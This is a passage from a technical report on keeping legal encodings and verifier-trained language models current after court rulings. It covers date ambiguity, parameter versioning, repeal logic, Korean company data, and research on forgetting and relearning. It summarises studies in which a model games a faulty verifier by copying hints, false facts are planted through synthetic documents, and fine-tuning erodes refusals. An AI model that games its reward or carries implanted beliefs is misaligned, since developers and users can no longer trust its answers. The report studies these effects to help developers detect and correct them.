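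Programmers may also have to interpret how the law counts time. Under section 121, a surviving spouse can use the $500,000 cap on a home sale "not later than 2 years after" the other spouse's death. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, point out that two years after February 29, 2004 is February 28, 2006 in Java's standard date library and March 1, 2006 in a common command-line tool. If the spouse died on that February 29 and the survivor sold the house on March 1, 2006, the cap would be $250,000 by the first calculation and $500,000 by the second. Monat and colleagues built a date library for Catala that lets a programmer choose the rounding rule or have the program stop when the result is ambiguous. Some laws prescribe the rounding and others don't, so programmers should record the rule they chose as part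 of their reading of the law.

### Dated values and software releases

Existing tools handle ordinary amendments well. OpenFisca, an open-source system for encoding tax and benefit rules, separates a formula from its *parameters*, the rates and amounts that legislatures often revise. OpenFisca's *Legislation evolutions* gives the example of a flat tax on salaries, with a rate of 20 percent from 2015, 25 percent from 2016 and 30 percent from 2017. On a salary of 40,000, the same formula returns 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 for the three years. When the legislature changes the rate, a programmer adds the new value with its start date and a link to the new law, without changing the formula.

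PolicyEngine, another tax and benefit modelling tool, works in much the same way. According to its *Writing parameters*, each parameter has a history of dated values, and the program uses the last one set before the date in question. *GEP 3* likewise tells developers of GETTSIM, a model of the German tax and transfer system, to add another dated entry whenever a value changes.

A history of this kind can hold only one value at each moment. PolicyEngine has a command that changes a parameter's value for a chosen period, which a programmer could use to correct the years before a ruling. The corrected history would no longer show what the program previously returned for those years. Some rulings also require a new formula with new inputs, as the Fifth Circuit's August 2026 test for limited partners did.

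Ordinary version control can supply the missing second date. Programmers keep source files in a system such as Git, which stores every edit with its date and author and can restore the files as they stood after any earlier edit. When another program requests a parameter from OpenFisca over the web, OpenFisca returns the dated values with a link to the source file in a numbered release. In its example, a basic income of 600 euros from December 1, 2015 comes with a link to release 3.2.2. A reader can tell from the date which facts the value governs, and can use the release number to look up what the program contained when somebody used it.

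A release date is an imperfect substitute for the date of a ruling. Programmers may take weeks to enter a decision, and the program will return the old answer in the meantime. A release may also change old answers because someone corrected a typing error, even though the law did not change. In the version history, that correction can look the same as a retroactive ruling. If programmers record with each edit any ruling or amendment that prompted it, along with its date, developers can distinguish an answer that was right under the law at the time from one that was never right.

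LegalRuleML, a file format for exchanging legal rules between programs, has standard places for this information. The *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (OASIS, 2021) lists among its features time parameters for a rule's validity, a field for jurisdiction and the address of the official legal source. *OASIS LegalRuleML* (2015), a tutorial by three of the format's designers, Palmirani, Paschke and Athan, also describes fields for the authority behind a rule and for alternatives, which can hold competing versions of the same provision. One file could therefore hold both the lawsuit and assessment readings, each with its own courts and dates.

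Programmers who exchange such files still have to agree on what each date means. While the standard was in development, Athan noted that its examples marked rules as "in force" or "efficacious", but neither its text nor its formal vocabulary defined these terms. The dates when a rule is in force can differ from the dates when it applies. A repealed tax rate is no longer in force but still applies to income from before the repeal, and a Revenue Procedure issued in October may not apply until January.

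### Repeal with and without past effects

*Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) works out how a logic for legal rules should handle retroactive changes, and distinguishes two ways of removing a rule. *Abrogation* normally stops a rule from applying in future but keeps the effects it has already had. *Annulment* removes both the rule and its past effects.

In one example, a 2006 law counts anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and a second law gives needy people free council housing. If the legislature annuls the first law in 2007, a tenant who earned 4,000 euros loses the housing right too. If the legislature abrogates the law instead, the tenant may keep the house. But if it also lowers the income limit to 3,000 euros and passes a 2007 law giving needy people medical aid, the tenant's old status as needy should not entitle them to that aid. An encoding therefore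 has to specify which past effects continue, and marking the old law as repealed does not do that.

One might try to handle a retroactive change by restoring the rules as they stood on the earlier date, removing one, and then repeating all the later changes. Governatori and Rotolo reject this because it produces two different versions of the same past date, with nothing to tell them apart. In their own model, each version of the legal system has a complete timeline, including its own account of the past. They write a rule as

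(r : A ⇒ B)ᵗ @ t′

where r is the rule's name, A its conditions, B its conclusion, t the time at which the rule is in force, and t′ the version of the legal system that contains it. The two times correspond to the first two columns of the penalty table. Chaplin's August 2014 pay needs three such versions: one from 2015, one from after the government admitted its mistake, and one from after the 2025 Act. All three describe August 2014, and a later one does not erase the others.

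In the second part of their work, Governatori and Rotolo trace a repeal through four linked rules, which they label with letters. Applied to the penalty under the lawsuit reading, the four might be:

1. If the penalty is for a missing report, the government must sue.
2. If the government must sue and the IRS assessed the penalty anyway, the assessment is invalid.
3. If the assessment is invalid, there is no lien.
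4. If the taxpayer has paid, there is no lien.

If the first rule is abrogated, conclusions already drawn from it can remain in force, so an old assessment remains invalid. If the rule is annulled, the assessment becomes valid, because nothing else in the new version makes it invalid. A taxpayer who has paid still has no lien, because the fourth rule independently supports that conclusion. The earlier version keeps the first rule and everything that followed from it, so the old answers can still be recovered.

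A US court ruling usually works like an annulment in cases that are still open, where it removes the old reading, and like an abrogation in closed cases, where it leaves final judgments in place. Governatori and Rotolo accept that the law sometimes cancels only some past effects. An encoding can represent this if it records whether each case is open.

Annulment is harder to program when a system carries conclusions from one version to the next. In the four-rule example, abrogating the first rule takes one added rule, but annulling it takes eight, because the system has to find and withdraw every conclusion that depended on it. A program that recalculates each answer from the rules avoids most of this work. *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (Rotolo, 2010) later found that simpler methods can capture significant aspects of both kinds of repeal under some restrictions.

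When developers replace an encoding, the verifier immediately scores answers under the new reading, but the model keeps what it learned from thousands of earlier scores. In this respect, it resembles a system that carries conclusions over from one version of the law to the next. The model has no list of which answers came from which rule, so developers have to keep that list outside it.

### Matching the code to the statute

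Programmers can find the code that an amendment affects more quickly if the code follows the statute's structure. Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen made this argument in the early 1990s about legal expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a case. They favoured *isomorphism*, a close correspondence between each part of the legal text and a part of the program. If a legislature amends one paragraph, the programmer can change the matching code and leave the rest alone. A program that merges several paragraphs into one efficient formula may run just as well, but the programmer has to take the formula apart whenever one of those paragraphs changes.

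Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala so that each legal paragraph corresponds to its own piece of code. They worked out the syntax with lawyers, who preferred full keywords to compact notation because they found them easier to read. Catala's default logic also lets a later paragraph remain a separate exception in the code, as it is in the statute. If Congress changed the conditions for the $500,000 cap, a programmer could edit that exception without touching the general cap of $250,000.

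After a court ruling, a programmer can't find the code to change by comparing versions of the statute, as they could after an amendment, because the ruling leaves the text unchanged. A comparison of section 6038 before and after February 27, 2026 would show no relevant change. The affected code may also lie outside the section that the court interpreted. For example, a programmer who enters the assessment reading by reversing the general rule on penalties changes a rule that section 6038 doesn't contain.

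Some rulings affect even more provisions. After *Loper Bright*, a programmer would want to check every part of an encoding that rests only on an agency's interpretation, such as the 730-day count for home ownership. These parts are scattered across the Code, but programmers can find them by searching the authority field if they have filled it in. They could also give each ruling its own block of code, with the relevant passage of the opinion beside it and links to every provision the ruling affects. The code would then match the law as courts and legislatures together have made it, but it would match the statute alone less closely.

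An encoding can also fail to match an amended law when the amendment's most important words lie outside the main text. Korean amending laws end with *addenda*, articles that set out when the changes start and which existing cases keep the old treatment. The official consolidated text keeps addenda at the end even after they expire, so someone has to work out which ones still matter. Bae's first method selected any transitional rule less than five years old that mentioned a provision already selected. It found 52 percent of the relevant articles, and 70 percent of what it selected was irrelevant. A program that read each article's start and end dates selected all the relevant articles and no others, although Bae wrote the correct answers after building the program.

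### Grading an encoding against company records

Programmers usually test an encoding against answers written by someone who read the same law, so the answers can contain the same misreading. Bae instead used the annual reports of listed Korean companies, in which each company states whether it is a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax, procurement and financing benefits. The resulting test collection, LexTemporis, covers 10,901 firm-years (one company's report for one fiscal year) from 1,677 companies over fiscal years 2015 to 2023. It also includes 39 versions of the governing Act and 45 of the decree that fills in its details.

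In January 2015 Korea replaced tests based on staff and capital with ceilings on average revenue. An addendum let companies that had qualified under the old tests but exceeded the new ceilings keep their status until March 31, 2018. Bae wrote a program for the law and compared its results with the companies' statements, first without the addendum and then with it. A company that outgrows the ceilings normally keeps its status for a three-year *grace period*, and a further version of the program allowed each company only one.

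| Version of the program | Agreement, 2015–2023 | Agreement, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue ceilings and grace period, no addendum | 87.8% | 83–86% |
| With the addendum | 88.9% | 89–90% |
| With the addendum and only one grace period | 89.1% | 89–90% |

The gain comes mostly from the years when the addendum applied. It adds only 1.1 points over all nine years, so a developer who looked at the overall score might not notice that the program had mishandled three years of cases. The companies' behaviour when the addendum expired also suggests that they had relied on it. Bae found 98 companies that exceeded the ceilings in at least one of the three years but reported the status in all of them. Of the 94 with a report for 2018, 29 percent then gave up the status, compared with 5.5 percent of all companies that had held it the year before.

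Agreement with company reports does not prove that a program states the law correctly. Bae applied the higher 2025 ceilings to all earlier years, which was legally wrong and changed 407 of 11,691 decisions on company size. Yet agreement for the size test alone rose from 85.3 to 85.8 percent, so a developer who measured only agreement would have preferred the wrong ceilings. Agreement probably rose because the higher ceilings let in some companies that had actually kept their status through the grace period or the addendum.

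Bae also used the reports to test two readings of a disputed sentence in the addendum. The sentence says companies protected by the addendum "shall not be deemed" small or medium enterprises under the grace-period provision. On one reading, the sentence only stops a company from using both protections at once, so the company can still start a three-year grace period in April 2018. On the other, a protected company never gets the grace period. Bae's program follows the second reading, which this report calls the no-grace reading.

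The readings give different answers for 189 firm-years, from 78 companies. The reports match the no-grace reading in 130 of them and the grace reading in 59. Of the companies, 51 mostly match the no-grace reading, 26 mostly match the grace reading, and one is tied. If companies were equally likely to match either reading, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6 percent of the time. Nineteen of the 130 reports that match the no-grace reading contain only "not applicable", which may not mean that the company lacked the status. Without them, the split by firm-year is 111 to 59.

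The wording of the reports somewhat strengthens the case for the no-grace reading. Six companies state when their status ended, and all six dates fit that reading. Nearly all the companies that match the grace reading repeat a sentence word for word from the years when the addendum still protected them, so they may have copied it without reconsidering the law. A company also gives up benefits by reporting that it lacks the status, which suggests that it had thought about the answer.

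This is fairly good evidence of how companies applied the sentence, but it doesn't establish what the sentence means. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation on the point, and a court could still adopt the grace reading. The one practising lawyer who reviewed Bae's program preferred the no-grace reading but recommended presenting both. Widespread practice can also be wrong. For example, an encoding graded against Centrelink's old decisions would have scored well for reproducing apportionment.

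Bae also relied partly on the reports to choose when the program starts a grace period, which the Act leaves in some doubt. Where the two possible starts gave different answers outside the addendum, the reports matched the earlier one in 280 of 370 firm-years. Adopting the earlier start raised agreement from 87.3 to 89.1 percent. To check that the choice did not depend on particular companies, Bae made it using half of them and tested it on the other half, where agreement was 89.2 percent with the earlier start and 86.8 percent with the later one. This test does not rule out an error that most companies share.

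Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from missing facts. Bae's program omits the rule that a qualifying company must be independent of larger groups, and about 32 percent of a sample of 60 disagreements appeared to involve that rule. Another 27 percent appeared to involve grace periods that companies had used before the data began. More complete facts could raise agreement without changing the reading of the law.

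In a separate part of the study, language models wrote programs from different selections of the Korean law. One program, written from the current law alone, lacked the addendum and instead gave companies that had qualified before 2015 an ordinary grace period. This produced the same answers as the addendum through 2017, but different answers from 2018 under the no-grace reading. A verifier that checked only cases from 2015 to 2017 would have given full marks to a program that relied on the wrong provision.

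Bae then compared two ways of supplying law to the models: a short fixed list of provisions and a fuller selection that included the addendum. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model, the fuller selection improved agreement with Bae's own program by 2.1 points but agreement with the company reports by only 0.6. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a model that matches a program more closely also reproduces its errors. The analysis was exploratory, and the planned comparison found no selection that was better across all four models. The result still gives developers a reason not to treat a high score against their own encoding as evidence that a model has learned the law.

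Two smaller comparisons show that the Korean result does not carry over to all law. In US income tax, the yearly amounts matter, since using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1 percent on half of 2,000 synthetic returns. In Germany, insurers decide whether a hospital that performed too few of a procedure may continue to offer it, using a standard of "justified substantial doubts". The share of such hospitals allowed to continue rose from 34 to 64 percent over the period studied. Programmers could not predict those decisions even if they stored every version of the numerical threshold, because the insurers were exercising judgment.

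### Finding the models that a ruling affects

A complete history of the encoding tells developers what the verifier would have returned on any date. It does not tell them which models they trained with it. For that they need a record for each *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. An entry for an invented checkpoint, C1, might look like this:

| Item | Entry for checkpoint C1 |
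|---|---|
| Starting model | The base model, with its version |
| Encoding | Release 12, knowledge date January 15, 2026 |
| Readings used in training | Lawsuit reading for the Second Circuit, on the authority of *Farhy* and *Mukhi* |
| Reference answers | The judgments they came from, with dates |
| Test set | Version 5, with answers as of January 15, 2026 |

When the Second Circuit rules in February, the developers search the encoding's history for entries on the penalty that cover that circuit. The search leads to release 12 and then to C1. It should also lead to any model they trained further from C1. If they trained C2 from C1 using only housing law, C2 may still have inherited the old answer about the tax penalty, so its record has to name C1 as its starting model. The record for an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model, also has to name that model,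 because the answers depend on both.

The reference answers need dates because a model may learn a reading before any reward stage begins, as the results of Hu and colleagues suggest. A record that listed only the verifier would omit reference answers drawn from judgments that relied on *Farhy*.

The test set needs its own version number. Bae's corrections to the labels extracted from the company reports changed 219 labels and filled in 355 that had been unreadable. Overall agreement barely moved, from 89.2 to 89.1 percent, but the split between the two readings of the addendum, which had been close, became 130 to 59. A developer who compared an old model's score on the original labels with a new model's score on the corrected ones could mistake the effect of the corrections for a difference between the models.

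Developers should also keep the answers where a model can't reach them during training or testing. Bae withdrew a first round of tests after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, a model given no legal text stated the correct revenue ceiling every time. Once Bae isolated the runs, the model stated it correctly in 60 percent of the same cases.

With these records, the developers can identify C1 and C2 on the day of the ruling and prepare two groups of test questions. The first group covers the penalty in the Second Circuit, where the answer has changed. The second covers the penalty in circuits that have not ruled, where the Tax Court's answer is still "no", and other penalties that the ruling did not address. The developers need to run the questions to find out which models still give the old reading, because the records show only which ones may have learned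 it.

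## How much of an old reading survives further training

Suppose the developers run those questions on checkpoint C1, and it answers "no, the government must sue" for almost every New York taxpayer. They then switch to an encoding of the assessment reading, train C1 further and run the questions again. The most direct measure is the *old-reading rate*, the share of affected cases on which an updated model still gives the superseded answer. If the model answers "no" to 12 of 200 questions about the penalty in the Second Circuit, its old-reading rate is 6 percent. The rate excludes questions about circuits that have not ruled.

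When the correct answer to a yes-or-no question changes, every wrong answer is also the old answer. On the limited partner's tax, though, a model could give an amount other than the old $0 or the new $15,300, which would be an error but not a sign that the old reading has survived.

A low old-reading rate doesn't prove that the old reading has gone. It can survive in three ways:

- *Retention*: the model still gives the old answer to a plain question.
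- *Fallback*: the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when the wording or the task changes, for example when a user asks it to draft a letter about a possible lien.
- *Fast relearning*: the model gives the new answer throughout, but needs less training to return to the old one than a model that never learned it.

Developers can measure retention with the original test questions, and fallback with reworded questions and different tasks. To measure fast relearning, they have to train the model on the old answer again and compare it with another model. Fast relearning matters because "no" is still correct for taxpayers in circuits that have not ruled, so even accurate training data will continue to include the old answer. But it would be useful if the Supreme Court restored the lawsuit reading.

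### Why a corrected reward may have no effect

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. If C1 answers the New Yorker's question eight times and says "no" every time, all eight answers earn 0 under the new encoding, so the mean and the standard deviation are 0 too. Programmers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use 0.0001. Each advantage is then

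Aᵢ = (0 − 0) / (0 + 0.0001) = 0

When the verifier marks all eight answers wrong, the model doesn't change. In Moya and colleagues' experiments, the program skips the update when this happens to a whole batch.

The group contributes only if at least one answer is "yes". If each answer is "yes" with probability p, a group of eight contains at least one "yes" with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Probability of the new answer | Chance that a group of eight contains it | Average number of groups until one does |
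|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 1,250 |

At p = 0.001, the model has to produce an average of 1,000 answers before the first "yes" appears, whatever the group size. A group of 64 contains a "yes" 6.2 percent of the time but takes eight times as many samples as a group of eight. When a "yes" appears among seven "no" answers, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Learning can therefore be very slow to start and then speed up. With groups of eight, about eight groups in the first pass would contain a "yes" if the training set has 1,000 questions about the penalty, but there may be none if it has only 20.

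The same arithmetic limited how far the old reward could entrench the answer. Under the lawsuit encoding, when all eight answers were "no", each earned 1 and the group also contributed nothing to training. The reward on this question therefore stopped strengthening "no" once the model almost always gave that answer, though rewards on similar questions could still have made "yes" rarer. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains that supervised training changes each word's score in proportion to the difference between the word's probability in the training data and the probability the model gives it. Supervised training on reference answers that say "no" therefore keeps strengthening "no" until the model gives it a probability of 1.

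Developers can use this property in reverse by training C1 on written answers that apply the assessment reading before they return to rewards. For a one-word answer with a probability of 0.001, the difference is 0.999, so demonstrations have their strongest effect on answers that are too rare for rewards to change much. Once "yes" reaches a probability of 0.1, about 57 percent of groups contain both answers, so GRPO can compare them.

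Another remedy is to put the ruling in the prompt. A model that reads the key passage of *Safdieh* before answering will probably say "yes" more often, which makes mixed groups more common. But the reward then trains the model to answer with the passage in the prompt, so developers would also have to measure the old-reading rate without the passage to see whether the new reading carried over.

They could also restart from a checkpoint saved before the reward stage, which may answer "yes" more often. This discards everything else the model has learned since then. It also doesn't help if the model learned the old reading from reference answers in an earlier stage, as it may have in a system like that of Hu and colleagues.

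Some versions of GRPO penalize the model for moving away from a reference copy. If developers leave C1 as the reference copy, the penalty works against the correction, so they should replace the reference copy along with the encoding.

### How a wrong verifier entrenches an answer

Moya and colleagues show how little training it takes for a faulty verifier to make a wrong answer dominant. They gave a small open model, Qwen2-0.5B, a table and six digits. The model had to replace each digit with a pair of digits from the table to produce a 12-digit result, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint with the right last two digits and at least one error in the first ten, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the hint.

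After supervised training on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, 30.5 percent of the model's test answers were right, and the verifier accepted 69.5 percent. After 20 rounds of GRPO, in which the model produced only 320 answers, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of test answers and 2.2 percent were right, on average over five runs.

An outdated encoding is in one respect a worse verifier than the one in the experiment, which accepted every correct answer along with the copied ones, so correct answers could still earn a reward. After February 2026, the lawsuit encoding gives the correct answer for a New Yorker a score of 0.

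Moya and colleagues also prove that if two definitions of a correct answer are both compatible with the verifier's marks, training produces the same record under either one, so developers can't tell from their training logs which definition applies. Developers who kept rewarding C1 with the lawsuit encoding in March would see the same high scores as in January. To find out that the answers had become wrong, they would need information from outside the training process, such as a lawyer's review or a list of new rulings.

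The remedy uses *audits*, which check whether particular accepted answers are correct. From the audits, the program estimates which change in the model's weights would make accepted wrong answers more likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then subtracts the rest from each GRPO update. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2 percent of test answers were right after 20 rounds. With audits of about a quarter of them, or about 72 per run, 95.2 percent were right.

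The experiment measured whether a wrong answer takes hold, so these numbers don't show whether audits can repair a model after months of wrong rewards. Every corrected run began from the same supervised checkpoint as the uncorrected runs and used audits from the first round.

The audits may not help with a settled answer either, because they too work by comparing answers within a group. If C1 answered "no" eight times under the old encoding and a lawyer marked all eight wrong, there would be no difference between the marks to learn from. In the experiment, the model already answered correctly about 30 percent of the time, so the marks differed within most groups.

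### What remains after the behaviour changes

Huang and colleagues tested directly whether a model keeps traces of a lesson after its behaviour has reversed. They used supervised training throughout, on three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, a model learned safe replies to harmful requests, then unsafe replies, then safe ones again. Other versions used bad and good advice, or positive and negative film reviews. Each stage used 8,192 examples.

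During the reversal, behaviour quickly returned to where it had started, however long the first stage had lasted, so the models had lost the first lesson as measured by retention. Huang and colleagues then took checkpoints from the reversal stage whose behaviour closely matched the starting model's and taught them the first lesson again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the lesson.

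They also measured the probability these matched checkpoints assigned to the texts from the first stage. In one run with safe replies, the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) was −1.376 for the starting model, −1.152 for a checkpoint with a first stage of 128 steps, and −1.041 for one with a first stage of 1,024. The last checkpoint gave tokens about 1.4 times the starting model's probability on average. The value did not return to the starting model's in any run or task.

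This comparison probably overstates the trace. The starting model had no fine-tuning on film reviews, and training on negative reviews also makes a model better at predicting positive ones, since both are film reviews. Comparing a short first stage with a long one is fairer and gives a smaller difference, about 12 percent per token for the safe replies and 2 percent for the positive reviews. Even this difference could partly reflect a longer reversal after the longer first stage. The relearning result is better evidence for a lasting trace because it shows a difference in how the models later behave.

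This suggests that an old-reading rate of zero could be misleading for C1. Training on new examples from circuits that have not ruled, all correctly labelled "no", might bring the lawsuit reading back for New Yorkers too, particularly if the questions don't make clear where the taxpayer lives.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation for such traces. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences from which three of the six had been deleted. At first, half of the expansions the models generated were deleted ones, but that share soon fell to near zero. The models could still interpret deleted expansions in a prompt and use them to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

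The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. Over t updates, a weight moves a distance proportional to ηt if the updates all push it the same way, but only η√t if they push at random, because random pushes partly cancel. The number of updates needed for a given change is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. In the experiments, the time taken to suppress deleted expansions scaled as 1/η, and the time taken to lose the underlying representations scaled as 1/η². At a third of the learning rate, suppression would take about three times as long and the loss of representations about nine times as long.

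Luo and colleagues found a similar gap with real text. They trained a model on English and French, then on English alone, and it stopped producing French within 100 steps. If they reintroduced French soon afterwards, the model showed fast relearning and recovered it at once, but after longer training on English it relearned French much less readily.

The gap between producing an old answer and interpreting it could be useful for a legal model. Developers want C1 to stop applying the lawsuit reading to New Yorkers, but it should still understand a 2024 judgment or a client's old letter that relies on that reading. The comparison with law is loose, however, because the main experiments only deleted expansions, whereas a court ruling replaces the old answer with a new one. When Luo and colleagues trained on new rules, they saw forgetting followed by relearning, and they leave a full analysis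 for later work.

Isolated facts may not last as long as a grammar or a language, because less of the training data supports them. Almost every sentence in a French text, for example, supports French grammar. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person's birthplace, university and employer were random, so nothing else in the data supported them. Fine-tuning a model on new people quickly corrupted what it had stored about the earlier ones.

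C1 may have stored "no" as an isolated fact about section 6038(b), and then training on almost anything might erode it. It may instead have learned the general rule behind the Tax Court's answer, that the IRS can't assess a penalty unless a provision authorises it. That rule would probably last longer, since other questions about penalties also rely on it. Developers can't tell which of these C1 learned by asking only the plain question. Zucchet and colleagues' result also gives them a reason to test facts the ruling did not touch, such as filing deadlines, after every update.

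### Which reading a model is pulled towards

Another explanation for quick reversals is *elasticity*, an account that Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model's pretraining text is vastly larger than any later training set. On this account, a model therefore resists moving away from its pretrained behaviour and tends to return to it when further training disturbs it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, give the pull of a dataset as

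F ∝ |D| × ΔKL

where |D| is the size of the dataset and ΔKL is the change in the divergence (a measure of difference) between the model's output and that dataset.

Applied to law, elasticity predicts that a model will return to whichever reading was more common in its pretraining text, which may not be the old one. If that text contained many articles on the Tax Court's decision in *Farhy* and few on the reversal, the model would be pulled towards the lawsuit reading, against the developers' efforts. If most of the text assumed that the IRS assesses its penalties, the pull would help the developers. In that case C1's "no" came mainly from the reward, and it might disappear more easily than they expect.

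Bach and colleagues found some support for the account at the level of single examples. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 3,000 ordinary instructions, choosing either examples with unusually large gradients (those that would change the model most) or examples near the median. The large-gradient examples left one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, closer to its pretrained version, with a divergence of 0.14 instead of 0.18. They also raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2.1 to 18.4 percent, while the median examples raised it to 5.8 percent.

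Many of the large-gradient examples had very short target answers, very different from the long replies the model would normally write. A correction made up of hundreds of bare "yes" labels would have the same feature, so full written answers might disturb less of the model's other training. However, Bach and colleagues measured safety and did not test changes to stored facts, and they found only a modest link between gradient direction and a return to pretrained behaviour.

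Elasticity, a pull towards the pretraining text, can't fully explain what Huang and colleagues saw, because it would not by itself make relearning depend on the length of the first stage. They consider the lasting traces compatible with elasticity but think another cause is also needed.

### Corrections that the next round of training undoes

Further training can weaken the new reading too. After a ruling, developers have one court opinion and perhaps a few dozen worked examples, so they may be tempted to show the model the same texts many times. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested how such repetition affects a model's mathematical reasoning after another, unrelated round of training.

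The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, already solved 94.7 percent of the test problems. Sheikh trained three versions of it on its own correct solutions, with 140 updates each. One version, the drilled model, trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Another trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. The third repeated the drilled model's problems just as often, but with a newly sampled solution nearly every time. All three then went through training unrelated to solving mathematics problems.

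| Accuracy on test problems | Before later training | After one pass of everyday instructions | After 20 harsher updates on instructions | After 20 harsher updates on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions about eight times | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Different solutions once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

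The third version was trained on as few problems as the drilled one but lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. The damage was also easy to reverse. After the harsher instruction training, five updates on new solutions closed 98 percent of the gap between the drilled model and the one that saw each solution once. Training on replies that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked about as well. Sheikh concludes that the later training had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it.

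The direction of the effect held across repeated runs and other models, but its size varied. In the 9B model's runs on its own solutions, the drilled version lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more under the harsher instruction training than the version that saw each solution once.

This experiment tests the loss of a skill. The correct answers stayed the same throughout, and the model could already do the mathematics before training began. When the model was taught an artificial skill it lacked at the start, the clearest harm from repetition was that it learned less. Correcting C1 resembles both cases because the model can already reason about penalties but has to learn a new conclusion. The result still gives developers a reason to measure the old-reading rate again after any later training, even training unrelated to tax. They could also write a new explanation of the ruling for each example,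 or mix some of the correction examples into later training. Sheikh prevented the damage in a gentler later stage by filling 6.25 percent of each batch with replayed original solutions.

The theory of Huang and colleagues gives one reason why uniform training texts are easier to undo. Take a point in a reply where the next word decides whether the model shows the behaviour it was taught. Let a be the probability that it does, uᵢ the probability of each possible next word when it does, and vᵢ the same when it doesn't. In the simplest case, where training on one word leaves the others unaffected, the model's own tendency to move back is

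rebound = −a × Σuᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σvᵢ²

and a negative value makes the behaviour less likely. If the model always begins the taught reply with the same word, Σuᵢ² is 1. If it chooses evenly among ten words, Σuᵢ² is 0.1. Suppose a is 0.9 and the other replies are spread evenly over ten words. The rebound is then −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89 with a single opening word, and −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08 with ten.

Huang and colleagues could not measure these forces in full-sized models, but they tested the prediction. They taught models to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary varied replies, or replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on more uniform refusals ended up less safe. They also lost safety faster from the same starting level when trained further, even on general instructions. By this reasoning, an old reading learned as a bare "no" should be fairly easy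 to dislodge, and so should a new one taught as a bare "yes".

### The new answer in one task and the old one in another

A direct question can also miss a model's fallback to the old reading. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem by planting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and testing how widely each fact affected its behavior. One such fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. A model that had only learned to repeat the sentence might state it when asked, then use 350°F in code for a smart oven. The study therefore set practical tasks, asked about consequences without mentioning the fact, and asked for rough estimates that depended on it. It also challenged the model, for instance by telling it that it had learned something false, or by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

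One study compared three ways of planting a fact in a model. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits selected weights to replace one statement with another. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true.

Models given a new fact in a prompt used it in practical tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Edited models did poorly on both. Models trained on documents applied most facts widely and defended them, unless the facts contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

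A new reading of a tax penalty is much more plausible than a new law of gravity. It resembles the study's false but believable recent events, which training on documents usually planted successfully even though they contradicted some training text. For C1, developers could generate client letters, exam answers and summaries that all apply the assessment reading to New Yorkers. This would probably reduce fallback more than a sentence in the prompt or a set of bare labels. The study does not show whether such a planted fact survives later retraining, because these tests changed only the question and the pressure on the model.

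Whether a model falls back on an old reading may also depend on what it learned to look at during reward training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Every face card counted as 10 during training. In the test, jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new values. Models trained with rewards handled the change better than models trained on worked examples, which tended to keep applying the old values.

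This result is encouraging for training with rewards, and it is one of the closest analogies to a change in the law. But the prompt always stated the rule, so the rewarded model could succeed by reading it. A question about the New Yorker's penalty normally doesn't state which reading applies. Rewards on such questions teach the model an answer, and when the law changes, nothing in the prompt indicates the change.

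### When a reversal is easy and when it leaves traces

Some of these experiments suggest that later training easily undoes fine-tuning, and others that fine-tuning leaves lasting traces. Huang and colleagues found both effects in the same models, which quickly retained less of what they had learned but could still relearn it fast. The two findings are compatible because a model's behaviour can change while traces of its earlier training remain.

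C1 should retain little of the old reading if developers can train it on demonstrations that give the new answer and resemble the questions it will later face. All the quick reversals above came from supervised training of this kind. If developers change only the reward, the model must first produce the new answer by chance, which those experiments did not require. This hardly matters for a model that still says "yes" a quarter of the time. But if the model says "yes" only once in 10,000 answers, training on a small set of penalty questions might leave the old-reading rate close to where it began.

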